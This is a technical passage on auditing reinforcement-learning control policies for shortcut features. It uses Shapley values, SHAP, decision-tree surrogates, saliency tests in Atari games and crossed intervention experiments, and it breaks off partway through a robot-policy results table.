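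The arrow and the distance would get equal shares even if the car read only the arrow. This is because Beechey and colleagues fill in missing features from states that match the known ones, and in those states 10 miles always comes with a right arrow. If missing features are instead drawn independently of the known ones, a car that reads only the arrow yields the full 0.5 for the arrow and zero for the distance. This seems better for finding shortcuts, but it feeds the network off-distribution combinations, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. An auditor can compute both versions. If the clock has a large share only when missing features are filled in from matching states, that share may come only from the clock's correlation with the cold.

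Exact calculation is rarely practical, because 20 features have more than a million subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate v(C) for any subset and another to output the shares for any state. They prove that sufficiently flexible networks would give the exact values at the optimum of training, though real networks may not reach it. Once trained, the networks can explain new states with little computation, and further training can update them when the policy changes.

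### How well SHAP rankings match lost performance

SHAP is a widely used set of approximations to Shapley values. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested whether SHAP's rankings identify the inputs a controller needs. They trained one agent for each of six simulated tasks (a lunar lander and five moving robots) and computed SHAP values for 1,000 observations per task. To measure a feature's importance, they averaged its absolute SHAP values for each action, scaled the result by how much that action normally varies, and then averaged over the actions.

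They then hid one feature at a time from the agent by replacing it with its average value for 100 episodes, and compared the remaining return with the feature's importance. If return fell perfectly linearly as importance rose, the correlation would be −1.

| Task | Number of inputs | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 | 83% |
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.83 | 69% |
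| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 | 0.1% |

In Hopper, the one-legged robot, losing any one input drastically reduced the return, whatever its rank. Most agents retrained without one input still reached a return of about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 with all inputs. The original policy therefore depended on inputs that were largely unnecessary for the task.

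Across the tasks, when losing a low-ranked input was very damaging, it was because the robot fell over or left its permitted range. SHAP measured an input's influence on typical actions, but a fall may depend on a small correction at a rare moment, so an auditor should also test the low-ranked inputs of any machine that can fall or crash. The auditor should remove these inputs in groups as well as singly, since removing several together often caused a complete breakdown even when removing each alone had little effect.

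The experiment is limited because an average value can be an unrealistic input, and results from one agent per task are weak evidence about other training runs. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP used here, fills in missing features from stored "background" observations. Using five or more of these gave reasonable accuracy, and clustering the stored observations worked better than sampling them at random. The calculations still took hours in the larger tasks.

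### Decision trees and other readable surrogates

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the policy. A decision tree is a common choice because an auditor can read it as a series of questions, such as "Is the clock past six?" VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, extracts one as follows:

1. Run the trained policy and record its actions.
2. Fit a tree to these examples, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would cost more return.
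3. Run the tree, and record what the original policy would have done in the states that the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the data and repeat, then keep the tree that performs best.

The third step matters for shortcuts because the tree's mistakes can lead to states that the policy never visits. VIPER needs a simulator and estimates of the return for each action. The auditor looks for splits on features that the inventory marks as unnecessary, and for necessary features that the tree never uses. The auditor should also measure how often the tree and the policy choose the same action on new rollouts. If the room is always cold at six, a tree can fit equally well by splitting on either the temperature or the clock, so a tree that doesn't use the clock does not show that the policy ignores it.

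Trees work best with a few inputs and a single action. Engelhardt and colleagues note that for robots with many joints, an accurate tree may be too large to read. When the inputs are images, the features in the tree may also be hard to interpret. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compresses each Atari image into 16 numbers, uses Shapley values to find the boundaries between actions, and fits trees and regressions to states on these boundaries. One branch of a MsPacman tree tests whether "Feature 12" is below 14,173. An auditor can follow the branch but cannot match Feature 12 to a game object such as a ghost or pellet. Agents that compute named concepts before choosing an action avoid this problem.

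### Counterfactual examples and critical states

A counterfactual example is a slightly changed observation for which the policy chooses a different action. If the policy has only a few numerical inputs, an auditor can search directly for the smallest such change. If changing the clock input by ten minutes makes the policy switch the heater off while the room stays at 15 degrees, the policy may be using the clock as a shortcut.

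Creating a counterfactual image requires a generative model. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a method that searches the policy network's internal representation for the nearest point that produces the desired action, then generates the matching game frame. The researchers typically trained the generator on 25 million game states, although a tenth of that was enough for meaningful results. The generated frame stays close to the original but may not look like the real game. An auditor can avoid this problem by searching recorded frames instead, but the frame found may differ from the original in many ways at once. The auditor then lists the objects that changed across many examples and looks for one that should not affect the action.

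A summary of critical states helps an auditor decide which moments to examine. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, selects the moments in recorded rollouts where the agent's estimated returns for its best and worst actions differ most. The auditor watches these clips and notes which features accompany odd behaviour. This takes little effort, but the summary may leave out a danger that the agent's estimates do not reflect.

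*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) explains policies that must earn reward while limiting safety violations. It trains two critics on the policy's behaviour, one to estimate future reward and the other to estimate future safety cost. A state counts as safety-critical if the estimated safety cost of the policy's chosen action exceeds a threshold. The software groups similar states into a graph, labels each group with both estimates, and shows which actions lead from one group to another.

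In a navigation task, this graph predicted 63.4% of an ordinary agent's actions, but only 32% to 34% of the actions of agents with added safety mechanisms. The error in its risk estimates ranged from 33.2% to 62.8% across five agents. Shefin and colleagues summarize this as an error below 33.5%, but that is true of only one agent. The graph can help users decide where to look, but it is too inaccurate to be used in place of the policy.

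### From a ranking to a testable hypothesis

Suppose that, over many rollouts of the heating policy, the clock has an average share of 0.30 in the probability of heating and the room temperature only 0.05. This ranking contradicts the inventory on both features, because the task requires the temperature but not the clock.

The auditor next looks at how the shares change during a rollout. Engelhardt and colleagues warn against reading sudden jumps as changes in importance. In Swimmer, one velocity's share swung from strongly positive to strongly negative only because the action had swung the same way. Comparing absolute shares between phases of the task is safer. The auditor can also compare versions of the policy saved during training. In the maze of Suau and colleagues, the start signal lost its influence at the far end as training continued, and a necessary feature whose share shrinks during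 training is worth testing.

The hypothesis should name the feature, the conditions, the change to make and the expected effect. "The policy uses the clock" is too vague to test, but an auditor can test "With the room at 15 degrees, changing the clock reading from six to noon will lower the probability of heating by at least 0.3." The auditor also writes down what would refute the hypothesis, such as an average fall of less than 0.05 over 100 cold moments from the logs.

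### Whether explanations help people find flaws

All these methods rely on someone noticing what is wrong, and user studies give limited reason to think people will. People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how well they understand the agent. Over 89% of the 63 participants in the study by Zuo and colleagues found VisionMask's maps helpful, but the question did not test what they had understood. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), counterfactual images improved participants' understanding of the agents' strategies, yet participants were not satisfied with the images. Their better understanding also did not help them choose the right agent for a task.

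Studies of how well people use explanations have had mixed results. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 non-experts on a simple strategy game. Their understanding improved significantly over no explanation only when they saw both saliency maps and bars showing expected reward by type. Participants who saw the counterfactuals from *RACCER* (2023) predicted agents' actions with 76.19% accuracy, but predicting normal behaviour is easier than spotting a rare fault.

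*ACTER* (2024) comes closer to an auditor's job. Its explanations show which earlier actions could have prevented a crash. After seeing them, participants looked at new crashes without explanations and had to identify the action to change. They succeeded in 42.59% of cases, compared with 42.22% for people whose explanations had only identified the responsible actions. This tests whether people can apply what they learned to new crashes, so the explanations might still help with the particular crash they describe.

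Shefin and colleagues asked 270 people which of two agents was safer. Depending on the safety mechanism, 70% to 90% chose correctly with the full xSRL graph, and 40% to 93% did with only the reward and risk estimates for single moments. However, participants had already watched videos of the unprotected agent failing and the protected one succeeding, which might have been enough for them to choose correctly. The study had no group without an explanation to test this.

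An organization can test its own auditors by planting a known flaw in an agent. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* shows how hard it is to choose a good flaw. The researchers trained Space Invaders agents that could not see part of the game. Hiding half the screen made the flaw too obvious, because the agent stayed in the visible half. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were. Hiding the agent's own ship worked, because the flawed agent scored almost as well as the normal one and people could not identify it by watching. An organization could give its auditors a similar pair of agents, with and without explanations, and count how often they find the flaw.

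### Matching the method to the controller

| Controller | Where to start | Main cost | Suspicion it can raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few named inputs and actions | Decision tree, with exact Shapley values | Simulator runs to fit the tree | A rule uses a feature that the task does not need |
| Many sensor readings, continuous actions | SHAP with clustered background data | Hours of computing | An unnecessary input ranks high or a necessary one low |
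| Camera images with recognizable objects | Object saliency over many frames | Software that finds the objects | The policy reacts to the wrong object |
| Camera images without clear objects | Patch saliency or a trained mask, then counterfactual images | Many network runs, or training a second network | An irrelevant region or detail changes the action |
| Safety-constrained policy | Critical states chosen by estimated risk | Training a risk critic | The policy accepts high risk when a certain feature is present |
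| Policy with memory | Shapley values that treat each remembered reading as an input | More inputs, so more subsets | The policy has dropped a signal that it needs |

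## Why an explanation does not show that the policy depends on a feature

An explanation method can rank features without revealing which one the policy uses. For example, suppose a Pong policy observes only two binary cues. Cue b is 1 when the ball is in the upper half of the screen, and cue e is 1 when the opponent's paddle is there. In training, the opponent follows the ball perfectly, so the cues always agree, and each is 1 half the time.

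Four policies move up when both cues are 1 and stay put when both are 0, so they behave identically in training. They differ only when the cues disagree. In this table, an output of 1 means that the policy moves up, and the last two columns give the Shapley shares of b and e when both cues are 1:

| The policy moves up when | Output at b = 1, e = 0 | Output at b = 0, e = 1 | Conditional shares (b, e) | Interventional shares (b, e) |
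|---|---|---|---|---|
| b is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| e is 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| Both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

*Conditional* Shapley values fill in missing features from matching situations, which is why they gave the arrow and the distance equal shares in the road-sign example. Here, too, each cue reveals the other, so each gets 0.25 whichever policy produced the outputs. The calculation never runs a policy on a mismatched pair of cues, so it cannot distinguish policies that differ only on such pairs. More rollouts failed to distinguish the two maze policies for the same reason.

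*Interventional* Shapley values, also called marginal ones, draw the missing cue independently of the known one. For the policy that reads only b, the average output is 1 when b is known and 0.5 when only e is known. The share of b is ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5, and the share of e is ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0. The method identifies the right cue, but it has to run the policy on the off-distribution pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to do so.

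Interventional values still can't distinguish the last two policies, which act differently whenever the cues disagree. The network's outputs on the two mismatched pairs distinguish all four policies, and getting them takes only two runs.

### Which Shapley values to use

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined missing features conditionally and used interventional values as an easier approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the interventional definition is the right one. Their main example works like the first policy in the table, and they use it to conclude that a nonzero conditional share does not imply that the function depends on the feature.

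Their positive argument is that a program's inputs cause its output. Suppose an experimenter sets the inputs in a group T to chosen values x_T and lets the rest vary as they normally do. The average output is then

E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

which is the quantity that interventional Shapley values use. The remaining inputs keep their correlations with one another but lose their correlation with the inputs in T. The equation concerns only the numbers that enter the program, so the experimenter does not need to know how the ball and the paddle affect each other in the game.

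*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both interventional and conditional Shapley values. Interventional values require off-distribution inputs, and conditional values require an additional model of how the features are related. Beechey and colleagues, who mainly use conditional values, cite the defence that conditional values measure how much the model depends on the information a feature carries, whether or not it uses the feature itself.

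Part of the dispute is about what "irrelevant" means. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate several meanings in *Null importance*, and whether the paddle is irrelevant to the policy that reads only the ball depends on which one is used. The paddle is functionally irrelevant because changing it never changes the policy's output. It is statistically relevant because it predicts the action perfectly. Neither cue is needed for predictive performance as long as the other is available, because a retrained policy could use the remaining one. An auditor who wants to know what this policy would do if the paddle moved independently of the ball needs the functional meaning.

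*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version that accounts for how features affect one another. If the ball's movement causes the opponent's paddle to move, the method gives the ball a share of 0.25 even when the policy reads only the paddle, because moving the ball would also move the paddle. The method can split this share into direct and indirect effects. It helps an auditor predict how a change in the world will affect the policy, but the auditor must first know the causal relations among the features.

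*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither of the two main versions of Shapley values is right in general. Interventional values describe the model, and conditional values describe the data. One test used a model of loan default and measured how far applicants could lower their predicted risk by setting a feature to its mean. Interventional values were the better guide, as expected in a test that changes one input and leaves the others alone. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that preferring to describe the model ignores the setting in which people use it. That objection matters when the question is how a controller affects people or equipment, but interventional values suit the narrower question of whether the policy reads the clock.

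A feature's share also depends on the baseline, the input used for comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function x₁x₂, which for binary inputs is the policy in the table that requires both cues. Comparing (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each cue a share of ½. Comparing it with (1, 0) gives the first cue a share of 0 and the second a share of 1, because only the second cue changes. Both results are correct, so a reported share means little unless the auditor states the baseline.

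### The impossibility theorem

Choosing the right version and computing it exactly would still leave a more general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what anyone can infer from an attribution that has two properties:

- **Completeness:** the shares add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the model's output and its average over a baseline distribution, such as the training data.
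- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, then a feature's share is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does *integrated gradients*, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

The theorem is about choosing between two descriptions of how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value, such as "the output stays the same" and "the output rises". It assumes that the feature is continuous and that the baseline distribution includes some values more than δ from the present value. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that fit either description near the present value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

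Let *specificity* be the probability that the auditor accepts the first description when it is true, and *sensitivity* the probability that the auditor rejects it when the second is true. Both are for the least favourable model in the class. For any decision rule that uses only the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

An auditor who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and one who always rejects the first description achieves 0 + 1 = 1. This is what "no better than random guessing" means. Because the result concerns the worst case, it implies only that the attribution alone cannot guarantee a better result than guessing, not that SHAP is wrong half the time on the networks people train.

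The proof works because the attribution depends on the model's average output over the baseline, and therefore on its behaviour far from the input being examined. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model fixed near that input and change it elsewhere to give the attribution any value they choose. Two models can therefore have the same attribution even if they behave differently near the input.

A simple case is f(x) = x, where x is uniform on [0, 1]. Completeness gives the only feature the whole difference between the output and its average. At x = 0.5 this is

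f(0.5) − E[f(X)] = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The slope there is 1, so any change in x changes the output by the same amount. The constant function f(x) = 0.5 also has an attribution of 0, but its slope is 0. If f were the probability of heating and x the time of day, an auditor could not tell from this attribution whether the policy used the time.

The theorem assumes continuous features, but binary features can cause the same problem. Suppose a policy brakes only when two redundant sensors disagree, and the sensors always agreed in training. When both read 1, each has a share of zero under both the conditional and the interventional versions. The shares must add up to zero because the output equals its training average, and they must be equal because the policy treats the sensors symmetrically. Yet changing either reading alone makes the policy brake, so a zero share is no evidence that a faulty sensor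 would be harmless.

SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's properties, and the theorem limits what an auditor can conclude from SHAP's results. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem makes a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether ordinary trained networks have this problem. They used ten networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets, and none of the networks was a control policy. They tested whether the explanations could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if changes of up to 10% of the feature's range would affect the output unusually strongly. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data,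 but no method did noticeably better than guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they provide little evidence about methods that score whole objects.

### What remains possible

The theorem does not cover every method. A gradient is correct for a small enough change, though not necessarily for a large one. Attributions also work if the auditor knows the model is linear. SHAP's interventional share is then the slope times the feature's distance from its mean, so dividing by that distance gives the slope, except when the feature is at its mean, as in the example above. The theorem also does not apply to learned masks and other methods that lack completeness or linearity, but Bilodeau and colleagues know of no general guarantee for them.

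Their own recommendation is to query the model directly. The auditor gives the feature several random values within the range of interest, runs the model on each, and concludes that it is sensitive to the feature if the output changes. This never accuses an insensitive model. If the output cannot change faster than some known rate L, the probability of detecting a change of at least ε within a distance δ is

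1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

after n queries. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of 92%. When ten features may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number needed for over 90% at roughly 20,000. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, so it helps greatly to have a hypothesis that names one feature and a range of values.

### Saliency claims put to the test in Atari games

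Researchers have often drawn conclusions from saliency maps without testing them experimentally. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about reinforcement-learning agents. These papers contained 46 claims, of which 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as a claim that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

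Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions, so they ran a simple test. They placed an extra pellet beside its usual path. The agent did not collect the pellet and continued with the actions it had learned in training.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters change the game state, and computed gradient, perturbation and object saliency before and after each change.

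In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks, and a ball that gets through a gap, or tunnel, in the bricks can remove many from behind. Tunnels are often bright on saliency maps, so people have said that agents aim at them. If so, a tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, the tunnel's saliency weakened if it moved left and strengthened if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern. Saliency therefore depended heavily on location. They present this result as curves, without a summary statistic, and they measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball, so an agent might still aim at tunnels where they usually form.

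**The Amidar score.** Amidar is a maze game in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using it to tell how far along its route it was. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, each over 50 samples and the first 1,000 time steps of play:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
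- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at a number from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

All four changes affected the agent's reward, some more severely than others, typically because the agent died early. The score's saliency nevertheless followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but in its results table all but one are significant. They are weak in any case, since even the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

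This experiment confirms that the agent's return depends on the displayed score. The saliency map highlighted the right feature but gave almost no indication of how much harm a particular change would do. Some of the altered scores were unlike anything in training, so part of the harm may have come from unfamiliar inputs rather than from a rule that uses the score.

In Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between distance and object saliency ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies, with no consistent direction. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was statistically significant.

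Atrey and colleagues also report no correlation for perturbation saliency, but their figures for ordinary play show significant correlations for all five enemies, from −0.191 to −0.320. Nearer enemies were somewhat more salient. When the experimenters set the distance, the correlation remained significant for only one enemy (−0.126). Something else that varied with distance during play probably explains much of the original pattern, although the experiment had fewer observations for the other four enemies and could have missed a weak effect. As in Breakout, the experiment tested the maps and did not measure how well the agent avoided enemies.

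### Finding a cue that the auditor does not already suspect

Atrey and colleagues began with specific suspicions, but an auditor often has none. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They used image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds, and planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

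They first checked by intervention that each classifier had learned what they intended. They added the cue to images it had assigned to other classes and counted how often it switched to the cue's class. A classifier counted as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% for every cue. They then compared explanations from the two groups to see whether the explanations revealed the difference.

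When Adebayo and colleagues knew which cue to look for, heat maps could reveal that a classifier relied on the tag or the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. Heat maps could also mark a cue that was in the image but that the classifier did not rely on. An auditor who did not know what to look for would be testing images without the cue, and on those images none of the methods could reliably distinguish classifiers that relied on the cue from those that did not.

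They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. No kind of explanation was effective for participants who had not been warned about possible false cues. For those who had been warned, only *concept activation* helped, and only for visible cues. This method measures how strongly a classifier's output responds to a concept that the user names in advance, such as stripes.

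Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues dispute part of this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the explanations from the two groups looked, and took high similarity to mean that an auditor would notice nothing. Cardozo and colleagues applied the same measure to artificial heat maps. Ideal maps, designed to expose the cue, scored 0.991, and maps of pure noise scored 0.996. Because the measure barely distinguishes ideal maps from noise, it is weak evidence that explanations fail.

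Cardozo and colleagues trained a second network to tell from an explanation whether a classifier relied on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for the final test. On images of simple shapes, the second network was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with lists of influential training images; guessing would be right 50% of the time. The explanations therefore contained information about the cue, although Cardozo and colleagues say that people often could not see it.

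This is only a partial rebuttal. The second network had learned from explanations of 140 other classifiers whose reliance on the same cue was already known, which is far more help than an auditor has with an unknown shortcut. An organization that could train so many copies with a suspected shortcut already knows enough to test for it directly. The criticism of the similarity measure also does not apply to the user study.

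Both studies used classifiers, and the difficulty may be smaller for some controllers. Adebayo and colleagues' hardest case was a cue missing from the images examined. In Pong, by contrast, the opponent's paddle is visible throughout the game. For other controllers, though, a cue such as a rare warning lamp could easily be absent from every frame an auditor looks at.

### Why explanations are still worth having

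Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool, and their Amidar experiment supports this. The map highlighted the displayed score, and changing the score then showed that it mattered. An auditor could also have suspected the score from an inventory of the inputs, but a controller with 20 inputs has 190 pairs that might substitute for each other. Testing every pair with 100 rollouts each would take 19,000 rollouts, so the auditor needs some way to decide which to test first.

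For that purpose, an explanation does not have to be right every time. If it points to a feature that the policy does not use, the auditor wastes one experiment. Wrongly clearing a feature is more serious, because the auditor may not look at it again. Auditors should therefore use explanations to move features up the list of experiments, but never to remove them from it. In the study by Engelhardt and colleagues, the walking robots fell over when they lost some low-ranked inputs. A less cautious rule would have removed those inputs from the list.

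Auditors can improve their odds of spotting a shortcut by computing heat maps on inputs that contain the suspected cue, and for the output that the cue should favour, as Adebayo and colleagues advise. For the heating policy, they would choose moments when the clock shows six and explain the probability of switching the heater on.

The auditor can also check whether the ranking is useful for a particular controller by using some of the experiments to test features chosen at random from the bottom of the list. If those features affect the policy about as often as the ones at the top, the ranking is not helping, and the auditor should use the hazard analysis to choose the remaining experiments instead.

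## Testing dependence by changing the feature

Suppose a policy drives a delivery vehicle around a depot. In the training simulator, a roadside marker stood just before every obstacle and nowhere else. The policy nearly always brakes in time, but saliency maps repeatedly highlight the marker. To find out whether the policy depends on it, an examiner has to change the marker and compare how the policy behaves before and after.

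The experiment has six steps:

1. State a claim that the result could refute, such as "With an obstacle ahead, removing the marker will lower the share of runs with braking by at least 20 points."
2. Choose the intervention, here deleting the marker from the simulated scene.
3. Hold the rest fixed, including the vehicle's speed, the weather and the contents of the policy's memory.
4. Run each random seed twice, once with the marker and once without.
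5. Measure the change in the action (whether the policy brakes) and in the return (collisions and lost time).
6. Make a control change of similar size, such as deleting a litter bin at the same distance. If this has the same effect, the policy is reacting to changes in the scene generally and not to the marker.

For claims based on saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues recommend naming the salient object, what the policy has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should follow. The behaviour is essential because no experiment could contradict "the policy pays attention to the marker" on its own.

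*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) shows how thoroughly an examiner can hold everything except the tested feature fixed. The researchers recorded every input an instruction-following robot policy received each time it planned its next movements. They then had it plan again with a different instruction but the same camera images, robot state, memory and random noise. The robot did not carry out the new plans, so each comparison covered a single planning step. In a full run, one different action changes every later observation, so the examiner measures the combined effect of everything that follows.

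Matched seeds make small effects easier to detect. In *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot policy ran the same 2,402 simulated episodes with and without one of its internal signals. It succeeded in 2,255 episodes with the signal and 2,213 without it, a difference of 1.7 percentage points (confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7). With unmatched episodes, the same success rates would give a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 3.2. If the published interval is also 95%, matching narrowed it about as much as doubling the number of episodes would have.

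*Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, gives two examples of a control change. The researchers altered a region right next to the cue and random regions elsewhere, each the same size as the cue. The neighbouring region is the stricter control because it tests whether nearby context alone could produce the effect.

### Editing the image or the scene

The examiner can delete the marker from the camera image or from the simulated scene. Editing the image leaves the scene unchanged, but some edited images could not come from a real camera, such as one that shows the marker's shadow without the marker. If the examiner edits the scene, the simulator draws a consistent new image. Atrey and colleagues changed the game's state for this reason, but changing the state can alter more than the examiner intended.

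They distinguish three kinds of intervention by what changes:

| Intervention | What changes | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Blurring the part of the image that contains the marker |
| Semantics-preserving (meaning-preserving) | The pixels and the underlying state, but not the concepts under study | Mirroring the whole scene from left to right |
| Fat-hand | The feature under test and, unintentionally, something else that matters | Moving the vehicle back until the marker is out of sight, which also puts the obstacle farther away |

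The name "fat-hand" comes from the literature on causal modelling and suggests a hand too big to press one key at a time.

Whether an intervention is suitable depends on the question. Mirroring the scene preserves "obstacle ahead" but not "marker on the right", so it is unsuitable if the policy may have learned which side markers stand on. Deleting the marker should change only that concept, and the examiner should check this for each scene. If the marker partly hid the obstacle, deleting it would also make the obstacle easier to see. The policy might then brake for the obstacle, and the test would understate its dependence on the marker.

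Sometimes editing the observation is a cleaner test than changing the simulation. In the heated room, lowering the simulated outdoor temperature would also cool the room. Changing only the outdoor reading shows whether the policy uses it.

### The crossed design

A single comparison shows what happens when the marker disappears from in front of an obstacle. A *crossed* design tests every combination of marker and obstacle. Suppose the examiner runs 200 rollouts of each and gets these results:

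| Scene | Runs in which the policy brakes | Share | Present in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and marker | 196 | 98% | Yes |
| Obstacle alone | 70 | 35% | No |
| Marker alone | 140 | 70% | No |
| Neither | 4 | 2% | Yes |

The marker's average effect is the mean of its effects with and without an obstacle:

½[(98 − 35) + (70 − 2)] = 65.5 points.

The obstacle's average effect is the mean of its effects with and without the marker:

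½[(98 − 70) + (35 − 2)] = 30.5 points.

If the 800 runs are independent, both estimates have the same standard error,

½√(Σ p(1 − p)/200) = 2.4 points,

where the sum is over the four shares p, written as fractions. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimates, or 60.7 to 70.3 points for the marker and 25.7 to 35.3 for the obstacle. With matched seeds, the examiner should calculate the interval from the differences within each seed instead.

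The policy therefore depends on both features, but about twice as much on the marker. Removing the marker in front of an obstacle lowers braking by 63 percentage points, well over the 20 in the claim. The policy still responds to obstacles without markers, braking in 35% of those runs compared with 2% of runs on an empty road.

Training contained only the first and last rows, where braking differs by 98 − 2 = 96 points. This is the sum of the two average effects, 65.5 + 30.5. Routine rollouts can measure the sum precisely but not how much each effect contributes, because a policy that ignored the marker could have produced the same 96 points.

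Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write the ideal for a robot policy as

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u),

where u is the feature that should determine the action a, and v is the shortcut feature. The training logs satisfy this equation however much the policy relies on the marker, because obstacle and marker always coincide there. The examiner can only test it on crossed scenes.

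Similar changes in action can have very different effects on return. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100, an unnecessary stop carries a penalty of 1, and braking always prevents a collision. Removing the marker from an obstacle raises the average penalty from 2 to 65, while adding a marker to an empty road raises it from 0.02 to 0.70. The marker changes braking by a similar amount in both cases (63 and 68 points), but nearly all the harm comes from unmarked obstacles. The examiner should report all four rows as well as the averages. The total harm also depends on how often the vehicle will meet each scene. If only one obstacle in a thousand lacks a marker, then for every thousand obstacles the controller will miss, on average, fewer than one unmarked obstacle and about 20 marked ones, because it fails on 2% of marked obstacles.

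If runs are expensive, the examiner can start with the scene on which the competing explanations disagree most. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, scores a possible test by

Σ p_h (m_h − μ)²,

where p_h is the current probability of explanation h, m_h is the result it predicts, and μ is the average prediction weighted by those probabilities. Suppose four rules seem equally likely: the policy brakes for the marker, for the obstacle, only for both together, or for either. All four predict braking when both are present, so that test scores 0. With the obstacle alone, two rules predict braking and two do not, so the score is 0.25, the highest possible.

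Guo tried this rule on small digit classifiers with planted shortcuts. The available tests included flipping, randomizing or removing the shortcut. After one test, the rule had identified the right explanation in 88.7% of cases, compared with 62.0% for a rule that chose the test with the highest expected accuracy. Guo's list of possible explanations always included the right one, which someone examining a real controller can't assume.

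### Crossed tests of robot policies

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, output robot movements, and learn from recorded demonstrations. The team trained each policy on two simulated tasks, picking up a bowl from two different places. The training data always showed each task from its own camera angle, so the policy could identify the task from the angle without using the instruction.

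The test swapped the angles. The *shortcut rate* is the percentage of these crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the task that the camera angle indicates instead of the one in the instruction. The team counted an attempt as a shortcut if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl location when it first closed. With the largest difference between the camera angles, the averages over three training runs were:

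| Policy | Success on trained pairs | Success on crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
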